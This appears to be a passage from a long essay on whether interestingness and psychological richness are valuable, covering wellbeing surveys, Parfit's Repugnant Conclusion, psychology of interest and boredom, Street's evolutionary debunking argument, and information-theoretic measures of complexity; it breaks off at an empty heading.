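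A rich life comes with more mixed emotions than a happy one. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* (Oishi and Cha, 2026) reports two studies, of 158 and 435 people, on which emotions best identified each kind of life. Happiness, satisfaction and a lack of regret marked the happy life in both. Passion, delight and grief marked the rich life in the smaller study, and thrill, compassion and grief in the larger one. People with rich lives also reported relatively little dejection in one study and relatively little unhappiness in the other, so the grief does not mean their lives were miserable overall.

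It is less clear that the questionnaire measures a single thing. An Italian version, tested in *The psychologically rich life questionnaire*, fits a single underlying factor, but in *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, the last four statements form a separate factor, which the researchers call "life mundaneness". Oishi and colleagues found a similar problem in a national sample of 1,562 Americans, where the general factor explained less than 8% of the variation in each of the four reverse-worded statements. People often misread reverse-worded statements, which may fully explain both results. But a gardener who is never bored may also never see the world differently, so escaping monotony and living richly could be two separate things.

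### What people would choose

Oishi's team asked 3,728 people in the United States, Japan, Korea, India, Norway, Singapore, Portugal, Germany and Angola which of the three lives they would ideally lead. Oishi and colleagues give the range across countries:

| Ideal life | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% (Korea) | 38.5% (Singapore) |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

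A happy life was the most popular choice in every country, and a meaningful life came second in most. Between one in fifteen and one in six people would give up both a happy life and a meaningful one for a rich one.

More people choose richness when the question is about regret. The team asked 1,611 American adults what they most regretted and how their lives would have differed without it. About 28% said their lives would have been psychologically richer, as did about 35% of a Korean sample. This doesn't show that so many people would put richness first, since someone can regret turning down a job abroad and still care more about being happy.

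The answers also depend on how the researchers describe the lives. *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, a set of studies that includes a survey of 707 Swedes, takes its adjectives from Oishi's work. The happy life is "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable", while the rich one is "psychologically rich, eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising". Someone who wants an interesting life might well avoid a dramatic one. The psychologist Todd Kashdan, who studies curiosity, points out in *Psychological Richness* that when Oishi's team let people describe an ideal life in their own words, they mentioned things like family, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly came up after the researchers gave people a list that included it.

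The popularity of happiness in this survey does not mean that people everywhere want as much of it as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* finds that many societies do not rank happiness among their top values, and that wanting very high levels of it is more typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People choosing among three lives can pick the happy one even if they would rank several other values above happiness.

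Suppose, though, that the figures are exactly right. If a life goes well when people get what they want, a German who wants a rich life above all would be better off with one. On other theories, she might be mistaken about what is good for her, and so might the majority who chose happiness. Kashdan describes a draft paper, not yet peer reviewed, that accuses advocates of richness of sliding from "some people value it" to "everyone would benefit from it". He compares a thrill-seeker with a monk who has spent decades in a stone room feeling mostly contentment. We can't infer from her enthusiasm for intense experiences what would be good for him. Oishi himself makes the more modest claim. In a piece for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he says that a rich life is another form of good life which some people seek, and that happy and meaningful lives are good too.

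Another objection in the draft is that the definition is neutral about whether an experience feels good. Starvation, a colonoscopy or the death of a loved one would then be good for people if it changed their perspective, and the more intense the misery the better. Kashdan adds the example of a man who eats the wrong thing in Bali, hallucinates on a tile floor for two days and comes home a different person. This objection is partly unfair. If an experience is rich because of its novelty and the new perspective it brings, extra pain from which he learns nothing doesn't make it richer. Someone who values richness can also count the pain against the experience, and judge that the illness was bad for him on balance even though its richness was good. But there is a real danger that people will treat pain as a sign of richness. Kashdan cites a 2025 paper of ten studies in *Psychology & Marketing*,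 which found that people who pursue richness are drawn to unpleasant experiences because they regard the suffering as growth.

### Interest as a good or as a pleasure

Even a perfect survey couldn't settle whether interest is good apart from pleasure. The philosopher Lorraine Besser, who worked with Oishi on the rich life project they describe in *What is a Good Life?*, has since argued that the interesting is a good of its own, most accessibly in *The Art of the Interesting* (2024). On her view, when something engages the mind and sets off new thoughts and feelings, the experience has a quality that people can value for itself, as they do pleasure. Hedonists, who think only pleasure is good in itself for a person, usually say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good. If that is a reason to value pleasure, people who have been gripped by something can say the same about interest.

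Besser's argument requires interest and pleasure to be different, and some experiments suggest they are. Oishi and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Paul Silvia and others in which people found novel and complex paintings, poems and polygons more interesting but less enjoyable than simple or familiar ones.

A hedonist can reply that interest is a kind of pleasure. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure, roughly, as a feeling that the person having it finds desirable in itself. By that definition, being gripped by a harrowing film is a pleasure, even if nobody would call the film enjoyable. Silvia's results would then show only that "enjoyable" has a narrower meaning than "pleasant".

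A woman who knows she will die tonight could spend the evening watching a comedy she is sure to enjoy or a film about a siege that will upset and absorb her. She won't live long enough for the second film to make her wiser or give her a story to tell. If she chooses the siege film and has no regrets, Besser can say that she gave up some pleasure for something else worth having. Sidgwick's hedonist will say that she found the absorption more desirable than the laughter, so the siege film gave her more pleasure.

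The hedonist's reply is hard to refute because it counts any feeling worth having for itself as a pleasure. But the hedonist also concedes most of what Besser wants. If interest is a pleasure, the welfare of 10 in the repeated world already includes the naturalist's fascination with species, and nobody can argue that a comfortable life must be better than an interesting one because it is more "pleasant" in the ordinary sense. Besser and the hedonist still disagree about how many kinds of good there are, but they can agree that interest benefits the person who feels it.

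On either view, Peer's fascination with table legs was good for him, so anyone who thinks his life was missing something has to appeal to a value outside his experience.

### Muzak and potatoes

Choosing a life for oneself is different from choosing what kind of world should exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives with a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. If the world with more total welfare is better, the larger population is better as long as it is large enough. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 1,000 lives with a welfare of 10 total 10,000, while two million lives at 0.01 total 20,000.

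A life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies just outweigh its agonies, or because it is painless and drab. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit imagines the enormous population living the drab kind of life, in which people never suffer but have only muzak (bland background music) and potatoes.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong blames the repugnance mainly on this choice. Parfit made the lives monotonous as well as poor, the argument goes, and readers react to the monotony. To separate the two, the essay describes four worlds:

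| | Interesting | Boring |
|---|---|---|
| High average welfare | Pala | The Pod |
| Average welfare barely above zero | Galactic Westeros | Muzak and Potatoes |

Pala is the small island society in Aldous Huxley's last novel, *Island*, where people are healthy and suffer little but also have art, philosophy, rock climbing and complicated relationships. In the Pod, 100,000 monks meditate in perfect bliss and nothing ever happens. Muzak and Potatoes is Parfit's world, with trillions of inhabitants. Galactic Westeros also has trillions, but they live as in *Game of Thrones*, with great houses, intrigue, love, war, beautiful art, slavery and misery. Some of their lives are wonderful and others terrible, and average welfare is slightly positive.

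Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion compares Pala with Muzak and Potatoes, and almost everyone prefers Pala. The essay instead compares the Pod with Galactic Westeros. Its author thinks most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed, even if they would not choose to live there, and concludes that Muzak and Potatoes is repugnant because it is boring.

No survey supports the claim about most people. The nine-country study is not evidence for it, because it asked people about their own lives. The comparison also changes too much at once. Galactic Westeros differs from the Pod in population, average welfare, inequality, suffering, art and love, so someone might prefer it for any of these reasons. The essay acknowledges that Galactic Westeros falls outside Parfit's original case because of its huge inequality.

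### Changing one thing at a time

A fairer test compares the 1,000 identical naturalists of the repeated world, each with a welfare of 10, with two million copies of one muzak-and-potatoes life at 0.01. Neither world has any variety among its lives, so if monotony explained the repugnance, we should no longer mind choosing the larger total. But replacing the naturalists with two million people listening to muzak still seems terrible. Someone could reply that the naturalists' lives are more interesting. Using the blissful monks instead removes that difference. Many people would still choose the Pod over Muzak and Potatoes, though both are boring.

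The opposite test keeps the two million poor lives poor but makes them all different. One person likes the sound of a kettle, another collects bus tickets, and a third enjoys the smell of rain on a car park, but in each life the pleasures only just outweigh the tedium. The alternative is 1,000 excellent lives that are also all different. People who found Parfit's conclusion repugnant will probably find this version repugnant as well, even though the larger world is varied. The square-root rule for diminishing returns would favour the larger world by 20,000 to 10,000, since no life in either world has a copy to reduce its value. A theory can therefore reward variety and still lead to a Repugnant Conclusion.

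A defender of the essay could reply that two million trivial differences don't make a world interesting. This is reasonable, but making the lives more interesting will usually make them better. If being gripped by something is good for a person, a life that is gripping throughout can have a welfare as low as 0.01 only if something bad cancels out most of the good. To make Parfit's people fascinated without changing their welfare, we would also have to give them pain. They would then have the life of ecstasies and agonies that Parfit set aside, and we would again have changed two things.

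In the 1986 paper, Parfit suggests that the larger world is worse because it has lost the best things in life. On the way from the excellent world to the enormous one, people lose Mozart's music, then something a little less good, until only muzak is left. This explains both tests better than monotony does. Even if there are many copies of the naturalist, each one has the discovery of how species arise, which is one of the best things in life. The kettle-lover and the ticket collector are very different from each other, but neither has anything that good. Parfit's explanation also suggests that someone might prefer Galactic Westeros to the Pod partly because it has love and great art.

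Monotony may still make a bad world worse. If there must be two million lives at 0.01, two million different small pleasures seem better than the same one repeated. This comparison supports the variety claim because the two worlds differ only in variety. But both worlds are poor, and most of their repugnance does not depend on how similar the lives are.

### Who pays for an interesting world

The essay allows that people might want Galactic Westeros to exist but not want to live in it. Most of us feel the same about the settings of novels. We can enjoy a fictional war because no real soldier dies in it and we can close the book. If the war is real, other people are wounded while the spectator enjoys it. The essay recognises this problem and gives the example of tourists who visit slums for the texture of extreme poverty without having to live in it.

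Preferring an interesting world can mean accepting severe suffering, even when average welfare is the same. Suppose Galactic Westeros has only two million people, half with a welfare of 10.01 and half slaves with a welfare of −9.99. The average is 0.01 and the total is 20,000, exactly as in a muzak-and-potatoes world of the same size, where nobody suffers. Anyone who prefers this Westeros thinks that the intrigue, the art and the wonderful lives of the masters are worth a million lives so bad that it would have been better for those people never to have lived. Bostrom similarly warns in *Deep Utopia* that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people who live through them, and that an uneventful and orderly future can be a great place to live.

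One response is to deny that the spectator and the sufferer are different people. The essay considers open individualism, the view that there is ultimately only one consciousness, which lives every life. If that were true, the slave would also be the master and would get the benefit of the drama. The essay sensibly does not rely on this view, and recommends acting as though people are separate, since they may be. Even if open individualism were true, the drama might not be worth the suffering. A being that endured a million lives of slavery for the sake of some court intrigue would probably have made a bad bargain.

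Another defence is that a world without suffering would have no tragedy, and perhaps no blues and no Dostoevsky. The essay makes this argument against the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and leave only degrees of happiness. It distinguishes suffering that adds depth to a life, such as hard training or grief, from suffering that achieves nothing, such as two years of paralysis followed by a lonely death. It suggests that even the pointless kind may be necessary, because otherwise "meaningful suffering" would just be suffering. But this is a point about the word "meaningful", which we might not need if all pain served some purpose, though the pain would be no less meaningful.

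The argument from tragedy is better, but it supports much less suffering than Galactic Westeros contains. Renée can feel the full range of emotion while reading *Anna Karenina*, without a real woman having to throw herself under a train. A writer needs some knowledge of suffering to write such a book, but history already contains a lot of suffering, and a happier civilisation could go on reading about it. Reading would not replace every good that depends on hardship, such as climbing a mountain. But mountaineers choose to climb, and they usually bear the hardship themselves.

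The essay ends with a rebuttal that ChatGPT wrote in imitation of the late philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its most forceful point is that the victims of history are not raw material for a cosmic drama. The essay's author accepts most of the rebuttal, and had already said that there is far too much suffering in the world and that interestingness does not justify it.

### A floor of welfare

The essay also calls interestingness "a luxury good". Its author read Huxley's *Brave New World* when he was young, lonely and unhappy, and its supposed dystopia of contented people sounded rather pleasant to him. He adds that someone in a torture chamber doesn't care how creative the torturer is and would much rather sit in a comfortable chair with a cup of cocoa.

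Even if interest is a luxury, it isn't limited to the rich. In a sample of 369 American adults, Oishi and colleagues found almost no correlation between social class and psychological richness (0.04), while among the students in their first study, social class was one of the stronger predictors of life satisfaction. They proposed the psychologically rich life partly because many people, such as those living through a civil war, have little chance of a happy one. These surveys do not conflict with the example of the torture chamber, because they did not single out people in extreme pain, which, unlike poverty, leaves no room for fascination.

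This suggests a compromise in which interestingness adds to a world's value only when people are above some floor of welfare. Everyone in the varied world has a welfare of 9, so with a floor of 5 we could still count its variety as worth one unit of welfare per person. The compromise also rules out Galactic Westeros, provided that the floor applies to each person. A floor on average welfare would have to be well above zero to rule it out, and even then Galactic Westeros could pass if the masters became happier while the slaves were no better off.

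But a strict floor for each person gives strange results in a large population. If interest counts for nothing while anyone is below 5, a single miserable person in a galaxy of trillions cancels the value of everything interesting in it, and curing her restores it all at once. We could avoid this jump by gradually giving interest more weight as the worst-off people become better off. But then a little more interest could make up for a little misery, which the floor was supposed to prevent.

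We could instead apply the floor to each life separately, so that interest counts only in the lives of people above it. This removes the problem of the single miserable person, but it would count the masters' intrigues in full while their slaves remained below the floor. We would need a further rule that interest has no weight when it depends on keeping someone else in misery.

Applying the floor life by life also gives the wrong result for Renée. She is not happy by the usual measures, so a high enough floor would exclude her, and her reading would not count in a life where it does the most good. The floor has to apply differently to the interest people take in their own lives and the interest others take in them. A prisoner who works on chess problems in his cell is better off for it, however low his welfare, and no floor should stop that from counting. A historian may find the same prison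 fascinating, which is good for the historian but gives nobody a reason to keep the prisoner there.

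## Where human interest comes from and what it can justify

The prisoner working on chess problems and the historian studying his prison are interested for much the same reason. Each has found something unfamiliar and expects to make sense of it. People are reliably attracted to this combination, but that doesn't show it is valuable. The attraction probably helped their ancestors find food, which would explain it whether or not an interesting future is better than a dull one.

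### New, but not baffling

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971) that people like moderately complex things best. A blank wall is dull and a screen full of static is irritating, but a patterned carpet falls between them. A graph of liking against complexity would be an inverted U, rising to a peak and then falling. *Examining Complexity across Domains* (2013) explains that Berlyne thought novelty, complexity and surprise raise a person's arousal, or how alert and stirred up they are, and that a medium level of arousal feels best.

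Only some experiments support the inverted U. *Examining Complexity across Domains* also cites many studies of pictures and music that found a straight line or no clear relationship, and *Liking versus Complexity* (2016) mentions others in which people liked medium complexity least. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* adds that nobody can determine where the peak should be. A defender of the theory can therefore call whichever picture people liked best "moderately complex".

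Even a clear inverted U in average ratings may not match any individual's preferences. In *Liking versus Complexity*, 30 people rated computer-generated grey images. On average they preferred medium complexity, but one group liked the images less as complexity increased and another group liked them more. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the first gives a simple, a medium and a complex image scores of 8, 7 and 2, while the second gives them 2, 7 and 8. The averages are 5, 7 and 5, so the medium image has the highest average although it is nobody's favourite. A planner who gave a whole civilisation the level of complexity with the highest average rating could likewise choose one that nobody likes best.

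*Berlyne Revisited* defends part of the theory. Studies that fail to find an inverted U still tend to find that complex things are more arousing, so the weak point is the step from arousal to liking. Liking is also different from interest. Paul Silvia's experiments found that people could be more interested in a painting they enjoyed less. He thinks interest depends on people judging that a thing is new or complex, and that they are able to understand it. A lecture on something they already know fails the first condition, and a lecture in a language they don't speak fails the second. In *What Is Interesting?* (2005), Silvia gave people an obscure poem, and those who were told it was about sharks found it more interesting, though its words were just as strange.

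*Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* (2015) measures how much each judgement contributes. According to *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review of research on personality and emotion, the participants looked at 18 works of visual art. A positive number below means that a feeling grew stronger as the same person judged a work newer or easier to understand:

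| | Interest | Pleasure | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.56 |

Novelty increased both interest and confusion, but people tended to be interested when they understood something and confused when they didn't. Pleasure depended on understanding about as much as interest did, but hardly at all on novelty. This supports the view that interest and pleasure are distinct responses, although Sidgwick's hedonist could accept the same results. Novelty also increased interest more in people who scored high on openness, a personality trait that includes a taste for art and the unconventional.

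People can become interested in something before they understand it. Berlyne wrote that interest comes from "disorientation" with a "promise of success". In *The stream of experience when watching artistic movies*, viewers continuously rated films in which shapes slowly became recognisable. Their interest began to rise about a second and a half before the moment of insight, which suggests that they were responding to the promise. But the promise can be false, and someone who wrongly thinks he is close to finding a code in random numbers may be fascinated for years.

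*Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type* (2024) notes that a book can grip one person and bore a close friend. Silvia's account explains this, since the friend may already know the subject or see no hope of following it. But the account may not cover everything people call interest. Parents can be absorbed by a baby's hundredth smile, which is neither new nor difficult. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (2025) calls Silvia's studies cornerstone research but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether curiosity is an emotion.

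### Alone with nothing to do

The best-known evidence that people dislike having nothing to attend to is *Just Think* (2014), in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported 11 studies. In most of them, people sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. Their average enjoyment was around the middle of the scale.

In one of the studies, 55 students first received a sample electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left each of them alone for 15 minutes with a button that would deliver the shock again. Of the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

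This result is striking, but people often exaggerate it. More than half of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and most of those who did pressed it only a few times. The participants were students, the shock was mild, and having a button in an otherwise empty room somewhat encourages people to press it. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group with the same button and something better to do, so it can't establish that boredom made people press it.

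*Eating and Inflicting Pain Out of Boredom* (Remco Havermans and colleagues, 2015) compared people who watched a documentary for an hour with people who watched one short clip repeatedly. Everyone could give themselves electric shocks, and those who watched the repeated clip gave themselves more. Boredom seems to make some people accept pain for the sake of a change, but this doesn't show that they value novelty for itself. Boredom is unpleasant, and they might shock themselves only to relieve it.

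### Why a taste for novelty might have paid

*Deep Utopia* gives four hypotheses about why people value interestingness. The steve.blog review quotes the first, that the value comes from "a kind of learning instinct and/or an exploration bias". Ancestors who sought out new information and varied challenges would have gained more knowledge and skill than those who didn't, and so left more descendants. The review finds the other three hypotheses less compelling.

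A forager's choice shows how this could work. Suppose her valley supplies 10 baskets of food a day. If she spends a day searching elsewhere, she gives up 10 baskets for a 1 in 20 chance of finding a valley that supplies 15 a day. With 100 days of foraging left, including the day of the search, success would bring her 5 extra baskets on each of the other 99 days. The search would therefore gain her 24.75 baskets on average, more than the 10 she gives up. With only 30 days left, the average gain would be 7.25 baskets, so she should stay in her valley.

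Foragers didn't do this calculation, but one who found unfamiliar valleys attractive would often have made the right choice. That attraction would also have made her search when she shouldn't. National Geographic's *Deep Survival* says that the drive to investigate is strong enough to kill young mammals, which is why parents have to restrain it. Selection would therefore have favoured an appetite for novelty with limits that suited ancestral conditions. If no better valleys were left, every search would be a loss, but the forager might still long to see what was over the hill.

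Other writers suggest different benefits. In *On the Function of Boredom* (2013), Shane Bench and Heather Lench propose that boredom pushes people to find new goals when the current one stops rewarding them. An animal could benefit from leaving an exhausted berry patch even if it learned nothing from the next one. Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that much human creativity developed as courtship display, which would mean that interesting people were better at attracting mates. Some features of human interest may also be side effects of other tastes. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* mentions the idea that people like pictures of medium complexity because their ancestors lived in savannas of similar complexity.

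These explanations have different implications for the future. A taste that exists for the sake of learning should fade when nothing is left to learn, but rotating between a few familiar tasks might satisfy a taste for leaving exhausted patches. The students in Wilson's experiment had already felt the shock and could learn little from another, so their behaviour fits a wish for change better than a wish to learn. A taste for display would need an audience, so it doesn't explain well why someone would press a button alone. All of these pressures may have contributed, and none of the explanations requires variety to be good in itself.

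### From means to end

Intrinsification is the process by which a person comes to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. John Stuart Mill's example was money, which people first want for what it buys and may end up wanting more than anything it could buy. Similarly, a student might learn the names of birds to pass an exam and still be watching birds forty years later for its own sake.

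Bostrom compares intrinsified values to "motivational flywheels", in a line that steve.blog also quotes. A flywheel is a heavy wheel that keeps a machine turning between pushes. Similarly, a scientist who has come to care about her subject for its own sake keeps working through dull stretches when she can't see a use for it, and often reaches a useful result sooner than if she cared only about usefulness.

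Evolution can also lead animals to seek novelty for its own sake, without their first wanting it as a means to something else. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes an experiment in which octopuses touched clams more when they were hungry but explored plastic toys just as eagerly when they were full. Rhesus monkeys, given a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers, worked at it avidly until they could solve it with high accuracy. Harry Harlow's 1950 experiments showed that monkeys would do this without a food reward. An octopus presumably doesn't think about the long-term benefits of investigating toys. Exploration was useful to its ancestors, and it now explores as though exploring were an end in itself.

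The distinction matters in a world where machines meet every practical need. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He asks whether people without such necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs". Intrinsified values are one reason they might not, because someone who already loves birds for their own sake doesn't need an exam to make him go outside.

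But intrinsification can preserve silly wants as easily as good ones. A miser who wants coins for their own sake has gone through the same process as the birdwatcher, so that process can't explain why one want is silly and the other good. If the miser is reminded what money is for, he may well feel foolish, whereas the birdwatcher can remember the exam and be glad that it led to something better. People who reflect on the origins of their love of novelty seem more often to react like the birdwatcher. Their reaction gives them a reason to keep that love, but it is also a product of a human mind.

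### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known debunking argument about value. A debunking argument tries to remove the reason to trust a belief or attitude by explaining where it came from. Street's opponents are realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Her argument goes as follows:

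1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value, both directly and through the basic likes and dislikes from which they reason.
2. A realist must say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent truth about value.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, human values could match it only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and leaving the course to the wind and tides.
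4. If selection did lead people towards the truth, it must have been because grasping the truth helped them survive and reproduce. But there is a simpler explanation. Certain values made people behave in ways that left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not the values were true.
5. Realists must therefore accept either that human values are probably mistaken or that they have a worse scientific theory than their rivals. Street concludes that people should give up realism.

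The argument looks strong when applied to interest. A realist might hold that the varied world is better than the repeated one regardless of what anybody wants, and cite people's preference for it as evidence. But the forager who liked new valleys would have found the same food whether variety was good, worthless or bad in itself. Her taste would have spread in all three cases, so its presence in her descendants doesn't help us tell which case is real.

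The realist could reply that people today can examine whether their preference for variety is justified, rather than just follow the forager's instincts. MacAskill does this when he considers whether variety's usefulness explains his reaction to the world of copies. Street answers that people can only test some values against others, and selection influenced those as well, so the test may miss errors that the values share.

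David Enoch, who defends realism, has another reply. If survival is good, and selection pushed people towards whatever aided survival, then their values will match the truth reasonably often, and the only coincidence is that what selection favoured is good. This would give some support to a taste for exploring, but only as a means to survival, which is not enough for the variety claim. A civilisation that was already safe would have no such reason to want more exploring.

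However, a forager who stared at the random pattern of pebbles in a stream would have learned nothing useful, so natural selection would have favoured people who paid attention to patterns they could learn. If "interesting" means what a person can still learn from, then human interest is a fair guide to what is interesting, but not to whether being interesting is good. The debunking argument therefore weakens claims about the value of interestingness much more than claims about which things are interesting.

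### What a taste's origins can and can't refute

Street needs only to show that liking variety is no evidence that it has independent value. Variety could still have such value, because a bad origin doesn't make a belief false. A man who became convinced that smoking is dangerous because of a dream would be right, but he has good reason to stop smoking only because there are also medical studies. A realist about variety likewise needs support from another source, such as an argument that doesn't begin with the feeling that a world of copies is worse. Aquinas had such an argument, but it depended on God's purpose in creating the world.

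The argument may also prove too much, because natural selection can explain the love of pleasure and kindness too. People who enjoyed sugar took in more energy, and parents who felt tenderness raised more children. If an evolutionary origin discredits the taste for novelty, it should discredit pleasure and kindness as well. Someone who prefers the repeated world because it contains more welfare can't use Street's argument against variety without also applying it to their reasons for valuing welfare.

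A hedonist can try to exempt pleasure by appealing to how it feels, but Besser makes the same appeal for interest. In a 2012 article on the objectivity of ethics, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to exempt a very general form of kindness. They argue that natural selection could explain favouritism towards relatives but not the principle that everyone's good counts equally, so that principle must come from reason. Even if they are right, the principle requires only that people promote everyone's good, and leaves open what that good is.

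These attempted exemptions help some claims about interest more than others. If experience can reveal that being interested is good, that supports the claim about interested lives. It gives little support to the variety claim, since nobody can experience the difference between a thousand copied naturalists and a thousand different people scattered across the galaxies. Similarly, natural selection gave people a taste for sweet things because they contained energy. A person who no longer needs the energy can still get something worth having from a peach, but hardly anyone concludes that filling the universe with sweet things nobody tasted would make it better.

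The dilemma is not a problem for people who never claimed that their values were independently true. Yudkowsky regards the wish for novelty as a human value that other minds need not share, so he can agree with everything Street says about its origins. Street herself thinks that a person's reasons for acting depend on that person's own values and what follows from them. On her view, someone who still cares about variety after learning why humans care about it has as good a reason to promote it as anyone ever has to promote anything.

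A drawback of this position is that if MacAskill's commenter thinks carefully and still sees nothing wrong with the world of copies, Yudkowsky can't tell him that he has missed a fact about value, and can only look for something else the commenter cares about that would change his mind.

A narrower worry about culture doesn't depend on Street's argument. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom tries to satisfy the values of the people now debating utopia, and that these values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. Bostrom himself says in the Clearer Thinking interview that it is hard to form a view that reflects more than one's "own idiosyncratic upbringing and personality" and reaches the "bedrock of value". The curiosity of octopuses and monkeys suggests that an appetite for novelty, at least, is much older than modern culture, but a preference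 for a varied universe over a uniform one may be far more recent.

### Evidence, welfare and standpoint

People may appeal to human interest in three ways when they argue about the long-run future. These have very different consequences if most of the future's inhabitants aren't human, which is a serious possibility. Arena Magazine criticises Bostrom for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare in his utopia. The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom's book asks what creatures very much like Bostrom would want. Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview that he hopes the future will go well for animals and digital minds too, but that the book sets the question aside.

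The most ambitious approach treats human interest as evidence of a value that would exist regardless of what anyone felt. If it worked, it would apply to every possible inhabitant of the future. A civilisation of contented minds with no taste for novelty would be missing something, even if none of them could ever recognise it, and there would be a reason to make their world more varied. But the approach works only if human interest is a reliable sign of this independent value, and Street argues against that assumption.

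Finding curiosity in more species would not strengthen the evidence that variety has independent value. Exploration helps animals survive and reproduce in forests, on savannas and on the sea floor, so selection would produce curious animals in all of these places whether or not variety had such value. A mind with a quite different history that came to value variety for its own sake would be stronger evidence. Whether to expect such a mind is part of the question of whether interestingness is objective.

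A more modest approach treats interest as part of human **welfare**. It needs only the claim that creatures with human needs live better when they are absorbed in something, not a truth about value that applies to all minds. This is enough to conclude that a future in which people were comfortable but permanently bored would be bad for them. But it gives no reason to prefer the varied world to the repeated one, because each copied naturalist is already absorbed in her work.

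Applying the welfare approach to other inhabitants requires finding out what they are like. A good aquarium gives toys to an octopus but not to a sponge, and the sponge is no worse off. A mind content with one task for a billion years might lose nothing by it, and forcing novelty on it for its own good would be a mistake. However, if that mind and a curious one would have equally good lives by their own standards, the welfare approach does not determine which one to create.

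The remaining approach treats human interest as a standpoint from which people may act without further proof. Parents who pass on Welsh because they love it and want it to survive don't first have to prove that its survival makes the universe better. In the same way, people who care about variety may try to leave a varied future. They can prefer the varied world to the repeated one, and choose to create curious minds instead of placid ones, without claiming that every rational being would agree.

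This permission needs limits, since any value can serve as a standpoint, including the wish to see one religion or one race everywhere. In a footnote about preserving nature, which the Bayesian Investor's review quotes, Bostrom imagines visitors from an advanced civilisation who insist on preserving Earth's "natural splendor", by which they mean its killers, fascists and death squads. They would consider it a tragedy if healthy people living in peace replaced all this diversity. Bostrom calls this attitude "appallingly callous", and the visitors could not excuse it by saying they acted from their own standpoint. People who value variety also have other values, such as kindness, which rule out treating other minds as exhibits.

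The standpoint approach also gives people little authority over descendants who stop caring about interestingness. If a later civilisation chose uniformity after considering the matter, people who had hoped for variety could regret the choice, and could have argued against it while it was still being made, but they could not say that their descendants were wrong about value. They might try to prevent the choice by designing minds that could never lose their taste for novelty. This would deny those minds the freedom to reconsider that taste, a freedom the designers used when they decided to keep their own.

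## Mathematical measures of interestingness

If human interest follows learnable patterns, interestingness might depend more on patterns in things than on human feelings, and mathematicians have precise ways to measure patterns. If a formula could score how interesting any object is, interestingness would be objective in the strong sense, because the score would not depend on any observer.

Three strings of a million bits each are enough to test proposed measures of interestingness. The first is all zeros, the second records flips of a fair coin, and the third is the first million binary digits of pi, which look as random as the coin flips although a short program can calculate them. Most people would find the zeros dull at once and the coin flips dull soon afterwards. Pi would seem just as dull until someone recognised it. A good measure should therefore score pi above the other two, at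 least for some people some of the time.

### Surprise and shortest programs

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the information in an outcome as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is its probability. An outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. Because rarer outcomes carry more information, people often call this quantity surprise.

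Surprise depends on where a string came from. A fair coin is equally likely to produce any sequence of a million bits, so a million zeros from it would carry a million bits of surprise, as much as any other sequence. The same zeros from a machine that can print only zeros carry no surprise, and neither do the digits of pi from a machine that can print only pi. On average, no source of binary digits is more surprising than a fair coin, so someone who wanted as much information as possible in Shannon's sense would choose random noise, such as television static.

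Kolmogorov complexity, which mathematicians defined in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. It depends only on the string, not on how the string was produced. A program for the zeros might take 100 bits and a program for pi 1,000, but the coin flips almost certainly need about a million, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer than 1 in 2ᶜ strings can be shortened by *c* bits or more, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits.

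The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the difference is limited. If a translator between two languages takes 10,000 bits, no string's complexity can differ by more than about 10,000 bits between them. The coin flips will take about a million bits in either language. Whether the zeros or pi has the shorter program could depend on the language, though, because a language might have a single command for pi. Finzi and colleagues see an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101. That is convincing for long strings of these two kinds, but for ten-bit strings a change of language could reverse the order.

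There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. A short program for a string proves that the string is simple, but a long search that finds no such program doesn't prove that the string is complex. Even if we could calculate Kolmogorov complexity, it would be a poor measure of interestingness, because it is high when a string has no pattern. The coin flips get a thousand times the score of pi.

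### Discounting the noise

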